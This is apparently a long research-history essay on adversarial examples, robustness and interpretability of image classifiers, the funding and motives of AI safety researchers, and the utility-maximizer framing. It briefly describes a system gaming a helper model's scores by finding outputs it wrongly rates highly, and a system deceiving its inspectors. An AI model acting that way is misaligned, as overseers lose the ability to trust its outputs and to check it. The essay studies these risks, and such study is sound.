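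In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful for anything except predicting labels. They built robust and non-robust picture sets in the same way from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and trained networks on them by several methods. With ordinary labelled training, networks trained on the non-robust set reached 65% of the accuracy of networks trained on real photographs. With contrastive learning, which uses no labels and trains a network to respond alike to two altered copies of one picture, they reached only 7%. The figures for the robust set were 88% and 78%. Non-robust features seem to be shortcuts that suit one kind of training, and less like hidden knowledge about dogs and frogs than the 2019 paper suggested. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust set had little robustness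 against AutoAttack with a limit on each pixel.

### Why robust networks are easier to read

The example with two numbers also shows why adversarial training might make a network's gradients more meaningful to people. The most accurate classifier here weights each number by its average for dogs divided by its variance (the square of the standard deviation), which gives weights of 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20. These weights are the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so the gradient points almost entirely along the second number, although dogs and cats differ five times as much in the first.

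Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training in such a setting behaves as if each variance v were larger:

v′ = v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

The constant λ depends on the attack budget. With λ = 1, the variances become about 2.62 and 1.11, and the weights become 0.38 and 0.18. The gradient now points mainly along the number in which the two animals differ most. As in real networks, robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The ordinary classifier is right about 99% of the time and the robust one about 86%.

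*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) had already reported this for real networks. In adversarially trained classifiers, the gradient with respect to the image followed edges and other details that matter to people. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) later measured how the size of the gradient at each pixel correlated with the edges in a picture, and found a correlation of about +0.56 for robust networks and −0.45 for ordinary ones.

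Adversarial training also proved useful for feature visualization. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used gradient ascent to change images so that they activated individual neurons more strongly in a robust network's last layer before the scores. They did this without the usual penalties or random shifts. The robust network gave recognizable features where an ordinary network produces noise. Each neuron showed the same concept whichever picture or noise the search started from, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most.

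Engstrom and colleagues also adjusted one photograph until its activations matched those of another. The result still looked like the first photograph when they used an ordinary network, but it came to look like the second when they used a robust one, so similar activations in the robust network meant similar pictures. They judged most of this by eye. The later Tübingen tests with human participants support their judgments, though photographs still helped people more.

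Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomized smoothing, like adversarial training, gives classifiers perceptually meaningful gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse. They trained networks to have such gradients, and the networks became more robust.

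Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offered an explanation for why the gradients of robust networks follow realistic changes to an image. Most small changes to a photograph, such as adding grain, make it less like any real photograph. If a network's output hardly responds to those changes, its gradient must point along the changes that turn one realistic picture into another. They proved that these two properties are equivalent for very small random changes, and their experiments confirmed that robust networks respond less to unrealistic changes. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) builds on this work, using adversarially trained networks because their gradients follow realistic changes.

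The MIT results are useful for interpretability, but they also suggest that cleaner feature visualizations can be less faithful to the network. The usual ways of reducing noise in these visualizations suppress fine, high-frequency patterns, some of which an ordinary network may use to choose labels. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that explanations of a network that uses such patterns can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network, so researchers would have to change the training. But adversarial training produces a different network with different features, so visualizations of the robust network don't explain the ordinary one.

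### Superposition as a cause

Research on circuits suggested another source of adversarial examples. If a layer spreads its car feature across neurons for several dog breeds, an attacker might activate that feature by slightly activating many unrelated ones. The overlaps add up, as small changes to many pixels do. Suppose the direction for "car" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 other features. Raising each of those by 0.1 raises the apparent car activation by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Ordinary photographs activate only a few features at once, so the overlaps seldom matter, but an attacker can search for a combination of features whose overlaps all raise the car activation.

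*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that in very small networks, vulnerability to attack closely followed the number of features stored per dimension, but it left open how much this explains in real networks. Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, took the idea further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 neurons and is trained to reconstruct the original 100. The rarer each feature is in the training data, the more features the network stores, because rare features seldom interfere with one another.

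Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition in 30 networks by varying this rarity. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except at a stage where features share a dimension in opposite pairs and vulnerability dipped. They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

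In a real classifier, nobody knows the full list of features, so nobody can measure superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis used an indirect sign. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features, on ResNet18 classifiers with different degrees of adversarial training. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoders could reproduce its activations, which is what one would expect if its features overlapped less. A many-step attack also increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. (A one-step attack barely changed it.)

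Gorton and Lewis acknowledged that they couldn't change superposition in a real network to see whether robustness changed too, so they couldn't say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes. The evidence from ResNet18 also fits the MIT account. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, it has fewer features left to store. The drop in superposition would then be a result of robustness and not necessarily a cause.

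Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied superposition in working image classifiers by narrowing the layer just before the scores. They used the overlaps between the directions for different labels to predict how an attack from "truck" to "car" would affect the scores of other labels, such as "horse" and "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the ten labels were represented in two dimensions. With ten dimensions, enough for each label to have its own, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded.

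In a simpler artificial task, removing superposition made all 1,000 attempted attacks fail. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, which seems right on the present evidence. The two accounts are also compatible, since one concerns the patterns in the data and the other concerns how a network stores them.

### Failures without an attacker

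Two of the *Distill* commenters, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, thought the MIT paper described a special case of a broader problem. They argued that classifiers learn any superficial pattern that goes with a label, and fail when the pattern changes, whether or not an attacker changed it. In one example, researchers removed everything except the finest detail from photographs. The results look plain grey to people, but networks trained on them can label half of ImageNet's test photographs correctly.

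Texture is a more familiar example. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% matched the shape for people, compared with about 31% for InceptionV1 and about 22% for ResNet-50. InceptionV1 also contains detectors for curves and dog heads, so a network can represent shape and still give texture more weight when the two disagree.

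The training data accounts for much of this preference. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, a ResNet-50 trained on those images classified by shape about 81% of the time. Scale also increases reliance on shape. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported 87% for a network trained on roughly four billion images, which is much closer to the human rate.

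For pictures degraded by ordinary causes, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built a standard test in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 kinds of damage, including blur, snow and heavy compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. For each kind, they divided a network's total error by AlexNet's:

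corruption error = Σ E(network) / Σ E(AlexNet), summing over the five levels

The score is an average over the 15 kinds of image damage, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100% and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored about 77%. On clean photographs, its error rate was 55% of AlexNet's, so several years of progress had helped much less with damaged pictures than with clean ones. Larger networks with broader training data have since closed much of the gap. *DINOv2* (2023) reported a score of about 28% for the largest of its networks, which were trained on 142 million images without labels.

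A classifier's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether it can recognize an input. A classifier of handwritten digits, for example, has no label for "none of these", and its softmax probabilities always add up to 1. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel reported in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) that one such classifier was on average 91% confident when shown random noise. But they also found that confidence was usually lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. When they compared random CIFAR-10 photographs with random photographs of unrelated scenes, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was more confident on the CIFAR-10 photograph in about 95% of pairs.

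Distinguishing similar sets of pictures is harder. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 and shown CIFAR-10, the best score was about 85% until *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) raised it to 96%. The paper's method starts from a large network trained on millions of other photographs and measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the known categories.

These scores apply to inputs that nobody designed to look familiar. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until a classifier was more than 90% confident in a chosen label, then measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. The results were similar for CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection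 of pictures and captions. The images it matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, and so did those it matched with a string of random letters. Larger training sets have therefore made confidence more useful for catching unfamiliar inputs that arise by accident, but it still can't be trusted when someone optimizes an input to raise it.

Test accuracy doesn't reveal these weaknesses, because the test photographs normally come from the same source as the training photographs. If elephant skin predicts the label "elephant" in the training set, it also does in the test set, so a network that has learned to recognize only the skin will still label the test photographs correctly. A high score therefore doesn't show that a classifier has learned the concept its designers intended. This matters for safety whenever a system will be used in conditions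 that its tests did not include.

To tell whether a classifier has learned the intended concept or a shortcut, a tester needs examples in which the two give different answers, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. Someone has to think of the shortcut before making such examples. Inspecting the network's features could reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, but the standard pictures of those features tend to leave out the patterns that people can't see.

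## Who did this work, who paid for it and what reasons they gave

Most of the people who studied how image classifiers fail, or what they learn, were vision or security researchers who did not mention long-term risks from AI. A few did write about those risks, including Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Dan Hendrycks and Paul Christiano, and they gave several reasons for their interest in classifiers. From 2015, some funders paid for research on classifiers as AI safety work.

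### Safety researchers and their neighbours

Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. Olah was then at Google and later moved to OpenAI, where he led the Clarity team, which did the work on circuits.

Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student at Stanford and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that treats advanced AI as a possible global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015) contains notes from a discussion of which security research might become important only once AI was far more capable. Steinhardt thought too few people were working on how to state complicated real-world requirements formally, a step needed before anyone can prove that a system meets them. In 2018 he and two other researchers published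 certified defences for digit classifiers.

Hendrycks published tests of classifiers on unfamiliar inputs in 2016 and on damaged photographs in 2019. He explained his reasons most fully in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), an agenda that lists robustness first among four areas of safety research. In the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that he had started planning its content five years earlier, around the time of his first classifier paper. He also wrote that he had deliberately left out the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and only hinted at existential risks, because many academics would otherwise have stopped reading.

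Christiano, by contrast, worked mainly on how people could oversee AI systems. He wrote about classifier research as an outsider who hoped to use its methods.

Other leading researchers described their aims in more general terms. In a 2020 MIT News profile, Aleksander Mądry, who led the best-known work on adversarial training, gave his mission as "doing machine learning the right way", with models that are reliable, understandable and robust. Security researchers had a separate aim. According to the UVA Security Research Group, the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, a multi-university centre led by Patrick McDaniel at Penn State, was for understanding and reducing the security risks of machine learning. Its members included Percy Liang and Dan Boneh of Stanford, who both also received money from Open Philanthropy's programme on advanced AI. A researcher could therefore belong to both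 the security and AI safety groups and write papers that served both purposes.

### Reasons given between 2016 and 2018

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by cause. Sometimes the designer chooses the wrong objective, and sometimes the objective is right but impractical to check often. In other cases the objective is right but the system still does harm because its training data was too limited or badly chosen. Distribution shift is in this last group. Their example was a cleaning robot that learns methods in offices that are dangerous when it uses them on a factory floor. They worried most about systems that make bad decisions silently in such conditions.

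*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent agents with the wrong objective, and that invoking them often led to imprecise speculation. Olah announced the agenda for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he likewise called most earlier discussion hypothetical and said it was essential to ground concerns in real machine learning research.

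Amodei and colleagues chose their examples from both supervised learning, which includes image classification, and reinforcement learning, but classifiers were not their main worry. They expected the growing use of reinforcement learning to make distribution shift a harder problem, and thought that systems which only give people recommendations could usually do little damage.

OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (24 February 2017) gives the clearest explanation for starting with something simpler than an agent. It says that thinking about AI safety usually means thinking about the very hard question of how to ensure that reinforcement-learning agents much more intelligent than people behave as their designers intend. Under the heading "Adversarial examples give us some traction on AI safety", it points out that simple algorithms of the time already behaved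 in ways nobody intended. It presents adversarial examples as a concrete problem that researchers could address in the short term, but hard enough to need a serious effort.

The post ended by inviting readers interested in the subject to apply to OpenAI, so it was also a recruitment notice, and a company has reason to make its research sound important. Still, the writers included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped devise the one-step gradient attack, so the explanation came from someone doing the research at the time. The writers also saw adversarial examples as a problem beyond classifiers, and described an attack that made an agent playing the video game *Pong* move its paddle down when it should have moved up.

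People who worked on long-term safety were following this research. Viktoriya Krakovna, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, reviewed the latest attacks and defences for its website in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* (Krakovna, 2017). She thought attackers were still ahead but defenders were starting to catch up, which looked too hopeful after the adaptive attacks of 2018.

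The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for theoretical work on superintelligent agents, also used image classifiers as examples. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a 2016 talk by Jessica Taylor, describes MIRI's new machine-learning agenda. The goal was to train a smarter-than-human system to carry out large tasks safely. One of its research problems concerned a classifier that learns to recognize cats from photographs of house cats and dogs. Those photographs don't settle whether a wild cat counts as a cat, and Taylor wanted the classifier to notice this and ask a person instead of guessing.

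One approach Taylor described keeps a list of rules that fit all the examples so far and compares their answers on each new image. Suppose one rule gives a lynx a 95% chance of being a cat, because of its ears and whiskers, and another gives it 10%, because of its size. If the allowed disagreement is 10 percentage points, the classifier flags the image as ambiguous and asks a person, whose answer helps rule out one of the two rules. For small sets of rules, a classifier can provably avoid serious errors this way without asking too often. But the proof assumes the correct rule is on the list from the start, and Taylor acknowledged that in the real world it probably won't be.

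Taylor used adversarial examples to illustrate a separate problem. A powerful system told to make a sandwich might make a toxic one, which would technically still be a sandwich. She expected such edge cases to become more common as systems searched through more possible solutions than people could consider. Her example from existing technology was the one-step gradient attack, which had changed a classifier's answer from the correct "panda" to "gibbon" with 99% confidence. The classifier's mistake represented the kind of edge case that a powerful optimizer might find and use.

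Christiano's reason, set out in February 2018, was that good average performance is not enough for a powerful system, because even one failure in a rare situation could cause quick and irreversible damage. He listed three ways to improve worst-case behaviour: adversarial training, verification and transparency. Nearly all the existing work he cited was about image classifiers, including the one-step gradient attack, the 2018 certificates and feature visualization.

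He also explained why none of the three was enough. Adversarial training fixes only the failures that someone finds, and each may be harder to find than the last. If the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, the tenth takes 17 minutes and the thirtieth takes 34 years, but a widely used system may run into that failure much sooner. Verification needs a precise statement of what counts as unacceptable, which nobody can write for a complicated task. Transparency might show that a system behaves well only under certain conditions, but researchers could overlook some of those conditions.

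Christiano was most interested in failures where a system uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful, which he distinguished from ordinary mistakes such as mislabelling a photograph. He wanted methods from research on classifiers, and he hoped they would still work on much more capable systems.

### Olah's four routes to safety

The fullest account of why Olah thought interpretability would help with safety is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Hubinger stressed that it was his own interpretation, but Olah replied that it was "pretty accurate". The account lists four ways interpretability could help, starting with the most important.

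The first reason was to inspect a system before using it. If researchers find that it has learned something dangerous instead of what they intended, they can discard it and train another. Olah's team practised by having one person plant a flaw in a network for a colleague to find. Hubinger noted that inspection works only as long as the system is not trying to deceive its inspectors.

The second is to change how engineers build AI. They mostly try many designs and keep whichever scores best, but with better tools they could choose designs based on an understanding of why those designs work. Olah also expected attitudes to change. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not worry about a bigger pile, but would worry about it after seeing an engineer calculate the loads on a bridge.

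The third is to judge a system's reasoning during training as well as its answers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, by Olah and his coauthors, had argued that this could train models to make the right decisions for the right reasons, but warned that it might instead produce a model that only looks good to the people examining it.

The last route, "microscope AI", would avoid building agents. Researchers would train a network to make predictions, study what it had learned, and decide for themselves how to use that knowledge. With Google Translate, for example, they would study what the network knows about languages instead of using its translations. Olah credited much of the idea to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and the name to Nick Cammarata. He told a reader that he did assume reinforcement-learning agents are more dangerous than other models, because they have "a much wider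 range of accident concerns". But he expected agents to prevail over microscopes because they would be more useful, and he was relying mostly on the other three routes.

These plans depend on people being able to understand very capable networks. Olah was hopeful partly because, among image classifiers, InceptionV1 seemed to him to have clearer concepts than the older and weaker AlexNet. He guessed that networks would keep getting clearer until they reached roughly human ability, and that their concepts would then become increasingly alien. In the later Tübingen tests, newer networks were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which is discouraging for this view.

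Understanding networks better could also help companies build powerful AI sooner. Olah accepted this, but thought the benefits for safety would outweigh it. He wrote that trial and error had so far done much more to improve networks than understanding them had.

Olah also had motives other than safety. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, he wrote that he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He had been obsessed with what goes on inside neural networks for almost seven years, and found even the partial answers beautiful. He might well have studied classifiers even if nobody had been worried about advanced AI.

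### Grants

The first large grant programme for AI safety supported a little work on classifiers. Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* on 1 July 2015 that the Future of Life Institute would fund 37 teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for the awards, which came to about $7 million. The projects listed in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* cover law, economics and autonomous weapons as well as computer science. Several projects aimed to teach AI systems human preferences, and one at MIRI concerned the interests of superintelligent systems. Christiano received a grant to study systems guided by what a human operator would have done.

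One project was entirely about image classifiers. Future of Life Institute's *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong* describes a grant of $121,642, less than 2% of the total, to Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech. Li cited the finding that imperceptible changes to pixels can fool a network. He wanted to estimate how much to trust a network's answer, so that a wrong label would not make a robot move dangerously.

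Two other projects addressed the same weaknesses but were not specifically about images. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, reports that Liang received $255,160 for systems that keep working when conditions change and detect when they can't. Thomas Dietterich, who later built the damaged-photograph test with Hendrycks, proposed methods for situations that designers had not anticipated. He wanted AI systems to first rule out unsafe actions and then maximize expected utility.

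Researchers who receive grants made for safety reasons don't necessarily share those reasons. Open Philanthropy, which had contributed $1,186,000 to the programme, reviewed it a year and a half after the projects began. By then it had become more worried about proposals that nominally addressed safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It didn't name any of these proposals. It praised a 2016 workshop that Steinhardt had organized with the programme's support, where one topic was how to train classifiers to withstand attacks.

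In May 2017 Open Philanthropy made a larger grant of its own, $1,337,600 over four years, to support Percy Liang and three graduate students (*Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, 2017). Liang's planned topics were, in order, adversarial attacks, verification, models that can indicate when they are uncertain, and ways to give AI systems goals in ordinary language. He argued that researchers could measure their progress on these problems, and that the general principles were reasonably likely to help against catastrophic risks, though that would be much harder to check. Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about which problems were most important, and its two technical advisers disagreed with each other, but it funded him and left the choice of topics open.

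Smaller amounts followed in 2017 and 2018. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 for research on machine-learning security by Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr. It said that this research examines how models behave in the worst case, and that it expected excellent work of this kind to be very important for AI safety. It also paid $6,771 towards a workshop on machine learning and computer security, and reimbursed Steinhardt and three others for $2,351 of technology costs in the study of attacks that classifiers had not been trained on.

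Most of the money specifically for adversarial robustness came later. Some came from Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, as recorded in Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2022).

| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Aleksander Mądry, MIT | around 2021 | $1,430,000 |
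| Open Philanthropy | Matthias Bethge, Tübingen | around 2021 | $575,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | around 2021 | $330,792 |
| Open Philanthropy | David Wagner, UC Berkeley | around 2021 | $330,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon | after August 2021 | $343,235 |
| Good Ventures | Chaowei Xiao, Arizona State | August 2022 | $200,000 |

These grants total about $3.2 million. Earlier Open Philanthropy grants, from 2017 onwards, total about $1.4 million, nearly all of it for Liang's broader programme. The first four grants in the table are described as supporting adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

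These grants show that by about 2021 a major funder of AI safety considered robustness worth supporting. They can't explain why Mądry, Wagner and Raghunathan chose to study classifiers, because all three had done well-known work on them by 2018.

### What paper counts measure

The most detailed count of research on these topics comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) started from a map that groups scientific papers by their citations. They searched it for groups whose papers often used terms such as "adversarial example", then read samples of titles and abstracts to check the topic. Judging by the samples, about 5,600 of the 6,154 papers in the robustness groups were on topic, as were about 4,200 of the 5,004 in the interpretability groups and at most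 2,900 of the 4,039 in the groups for reward learning, in which a system infers what people want instead of being told.

The counts don't measure how many researchers were motivated by safety, because Toner and Acharya selected papers by subject and did not ask why researchers wrote them. They noted that much of the work on reward learning seemed to be about making robots more responsive to individual users. They suggested that European interest in interpretability may be partly due to a 2016 privacy law, which some lawyers read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The robustness category includes ordinary computer security. The totals also include work that is not about images or falls outside 2015–2020, and they probably omit some work on reward learning that the map groups with general reinforcement learning.

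Toner and Acharya also found a group of 1,268 papers and books about the future and risks of AI. It included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, although the agenda covers distribution shift. Because the groups are based on citations, this suggests that writing on AI risk was linked more closely to other writing on AI risk than to the thousands of papers on adversarial examples.

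### Doubts among alignment researchers

Hendrycks thought that some alignment researchers looked down on work like his. In his 2021 comment in the Alignment Newsletter, he warned that the field would not grow if its members continued to "actively exclude or sneer at people" who studied problems such as adversarial attacks, and he called this behavior "textbook territorialism". He considered research on these problems useful for both near-term and long-term safety. He also objected to presenting every safety problem as a reinforcement learning problem. He agreed that an existential catastrophe would probably require a capable agent, but thought researchers could often study the relevant problems better in other systems.

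Hendrycks had a stake in the matter, and he did not name anyone or say how common this dismissive attitude was. Not all alignment researchers shared it. Steinhardt advised a major funder, and Christiano considered worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI might be impossible.

Hendrycks disputed one reason for giving robustness a low priority, the expectation that systems will become robust anyway as they become more capable. He wrote that even systems with superhuman abilities might not be very reliable, and that nobody yet had a classifier of handwritten digits that could be trusted on unusual inputs. In 2018, Christiano had described safety researchers as, in his experience, extremely pessimistic about making AI reliable, partly because they imagined having to supervise models much smarter than the supervisor. People who expect robustness to come with capability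 and people who think it is hopeless will both see little point in working to make classifiers more robust.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gave a more specific reason for this work, which concerned plans to use one AI system to help train or check another. If the helper's scores serve as the training signal, training rewards the main system for finding outputs that the helper wrongly rates highly, much as an attacker looks for images that fool a classifier. The danger is smaller when the helper is an interpretability tool whose findings aren't part of the main system's goal. Hendrycks had similarly argued in 2021 that any model standing in for what people want must withstand systems that optimize against it.

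Most doubts about interpretability were about whether it could succeed. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, thought that alignment researchers underrated Olah's views and that the first three routes were good reasons to do the work. He was less convinced by microscope AI. Programs for the board game Go had been stronger than any human for several years, and players had learned a lot from the programs' moves, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside one. He also doubted that the work on circuits, which was done by hand, could scale to much larger networks.

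Another reader, Ben Pace, questioned whether understanding a system somewhat better would make it somewhat safer. Olah's team hoped to translate a network into readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux operating system's kernel. Pace replied that large programs are typically very hard to secure if their builders did not design them to be secure.

Olah was used to hearing that his methods would fail on models that plan, use language or are much larger. He called this a reasonable concern, but answered that in 2013 many people had also thought it impossible to really understand vision models.

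## Whether the classifier work undercuts the claim about utility maximizers

Research on image classifiers refutes the claim that the utility-maximizer framing alone determined what safety researchers worked on, but the framing's critics have not gone that far. The research is weaker evidence against the milder claim that the framing was the main influence, because researchers often justified classifier work by what it might teach them about agents.

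### What the critics say

Even Eric Drexler, who has put the complaint about as strongly as anyone, made only the weak version of it, that alignment research gave too much of its attention to agents. Looking back at his 2019 report in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that equating superintelligence with a superintelligent agent had "skewed the balance of alignment research". But he called his own picture, in which many AI services each do particular tasks, an addition to the agent picture, and he took the importance of agent-focused worries for granted.

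*The problem with the word alignment* (Grietzer, 2024) lists six different problems that people call "the alignment problem", including preventing a takeover by AI agents, making AI reasoning intelligible to people, and making systems good at the tasks they are given. One popular view, which Grietzer traced to a research group at UC Berkeley in the late 2010s, reduces all six to teaching an agent a human utility function. On this view, an advanced AI agent either has such a function or has a motive to take over. Grietzer thought the view had since lost ground in technical research but still influenced discussions of strategy. The essay came from the AI Objectives Institute, which wants more focus on companies, states and other institutions, so Grietzer had a reason to present the older view as narrow.

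*Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a harsher version. The opening post places talk of expected utility maximizers somewhere between a distraction and actively harmful, partly because it risks "diverting attention from other more plausible pathways to doom". Its author admitted to writing quickly and perhaps too confidently. One reader asked whether anyone had actually talked about AI risk in these terms lately. (The post had named staff at MIRI.)

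Two replies in the same discussion explain why theorists might have favoured maximizers without expecting anyone to build one. One reader said that theorists lacked good mathematics for goal-directed systems that fall short of maximizing expected utility. Another pointed out that a maximizer may keep the same goals when it examines and modifies itself, which makes it easier to reason about. Drexler had said in a 2018 talk that before deep learning took off, nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so people started from the intelligent actors they knew, human beings, and abstracted until they had a rational agent with a utility function.

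None of these critics holds the strong version, and the theoretical literature doesn't fit it well either. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, early theorists spent the 2010s arguing over which of several designs was safest. One was the oracle, which answers a question and then waits for the next.

### The argument and the question of motive

The case against the strong version has three premises and a conclusion:

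1. Between 2015 and 2020, safety researchers did substantial work on image classifiers.
2. They did it for the sake of safety.
3. Their reasons did not depend on picturing advanced AI as a utility maximizer.
4. Therefore, something besides that picture influenced what safety researchers worked on.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The claim about the amount of work is hard to dispute, since Olah's team spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1. The claims about motives and reasons are more doubtful.

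Much of the research on classifiers would have happened even if nobody had worried about advanced AI, since most of the people doing it were vision or security researchers. That doesn't defend the strong version of the claim, which is about how safety researchers spent their time, whether or not others would have covered the same subject. Olah's admission that beauty probably motivated him more than optimism doesn't defend it either. His remark weakens the idea that a rival theory of the danger led him to classifiers, but if a taste for beauty led him there, the utility-maximizer picture still did not determine his choice alone.

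The work of outsiders matters more for the weak version. Suppose 2,000 people already study adversarial examples and 50 study how to give agents the right goals. Twenty more researchers would increase the first group by 1% and the second by 40%. A newcomer who thought the two problems equally important could sensibly join the smaller group. So if only a small share of safety researchers worked on classifiers, that would not prove the rest were preoccupied with maximizers, because they may have thought vision researchers were already studying the subject enough.

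### Which reasons need a maximizer

One way to test the third premise is to remove the utility maximizer from each reason and see whether the reason still makes sense.

| Reason for the work | Who gave it | Without a utility maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| A system may fail silently in conditions unlike its training | Amodei and colleagues | Still makes sense |
| A wrong label may make a robot move dangerously | Fuxin Li | Still makes sense |
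| People could learn from networks instead of building agents | Olah | Makes sense if agents are dangerous for any reason |
| One rare failure of a powerful system may be irreversible | Christiano | Makes sense for any powerful system |
| A model of what people want must withstand a system that optimizes against it | Hendrycks | Loses most of its force |
| A powerful search will find strange solutions that technically fit the request | Taylor | Loses most of its force |

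The cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues described is an agent, but it fails on the factory floor because it lacks knowledge of factories. A robot that repeated fixed routines from the office would fail there too. Li's case is a clearer counterexample, because his worry required only a network that gives a wrong answer and a machine that acts on it. His safety grant was small, but one case is enough to refute a claim that a single factor determined people's work.

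Hendrycks gave reasons of both kinds in his 2021 comments in the Alignment Newsletter. He thought that methods for recognizing unfamiliar inputs could help detect engineered microorganisms and malicious users, neither of which involves a maximizer. But he justified adversarial robustness by the danger of proxy gaming, in which a system raises a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to represent. He also feared that agents would become unreliable in extreme conditions and start optimizing hard for the wrong thing. He made these comments five years after his first classifier paper, so they are better evidence of how he defended the work than of why he began it.

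Olah's microscope AI seems to be the best evidence that the classifier work was independent of the idea of AI as a utility maximizer. It does depend on a worry about agents in general, since it appeals as an alternative to them only if they are dangerous. But Olah thought they were dangerous because of the range of accidents they could have, and such accidents don't require a fixed utility function. Microscope AI therefore depends much less on the particular picture of an agent that Drexler and Grietzer criticized.

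Other researchers openly used classifiers as stand-ins for future agents, as OpenAI did in a 2017 post on adversarial examples. Stanislav Fort, in the title of a more recent post listed under *Adversarial Examples (AI)* on the AI Alignment Forum, calls solving attacks in computer vision a "baby version of general AI alignment".

Researchers' stated reasons are a more useful test of the strong version than whether their work could count as preparation for maximizers. Some of those reasons mentioned or needed an eventual maximizer, but Li's reason and the one about silent failures did not, which is enough for the conclusion. Arguments about maximizers concern systems that companies may eventually build, so a defender of the strong version could count any study of present networks as preparation. But then every possible experiment would fit the claim, and we could learn nothing from it about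 what researchers chose.

### Four studies that joined classifiers and agents

The two lines of research also overlapped, which makes it harder to treat one as independent evidence about the other.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied attacks developed for classifiers to agents trained by reinforcement learning. This works because a game-playing policy that takes the screen as input has much the same form as a classifier, with joystick moves in place of labels, so an attacker can use gradients in the same way to lower the score of the policy's highest-scoring move. An error may also do more harm to an agent than to a classifier, because a wrong move leaves the agent in a worse position in the next frame.

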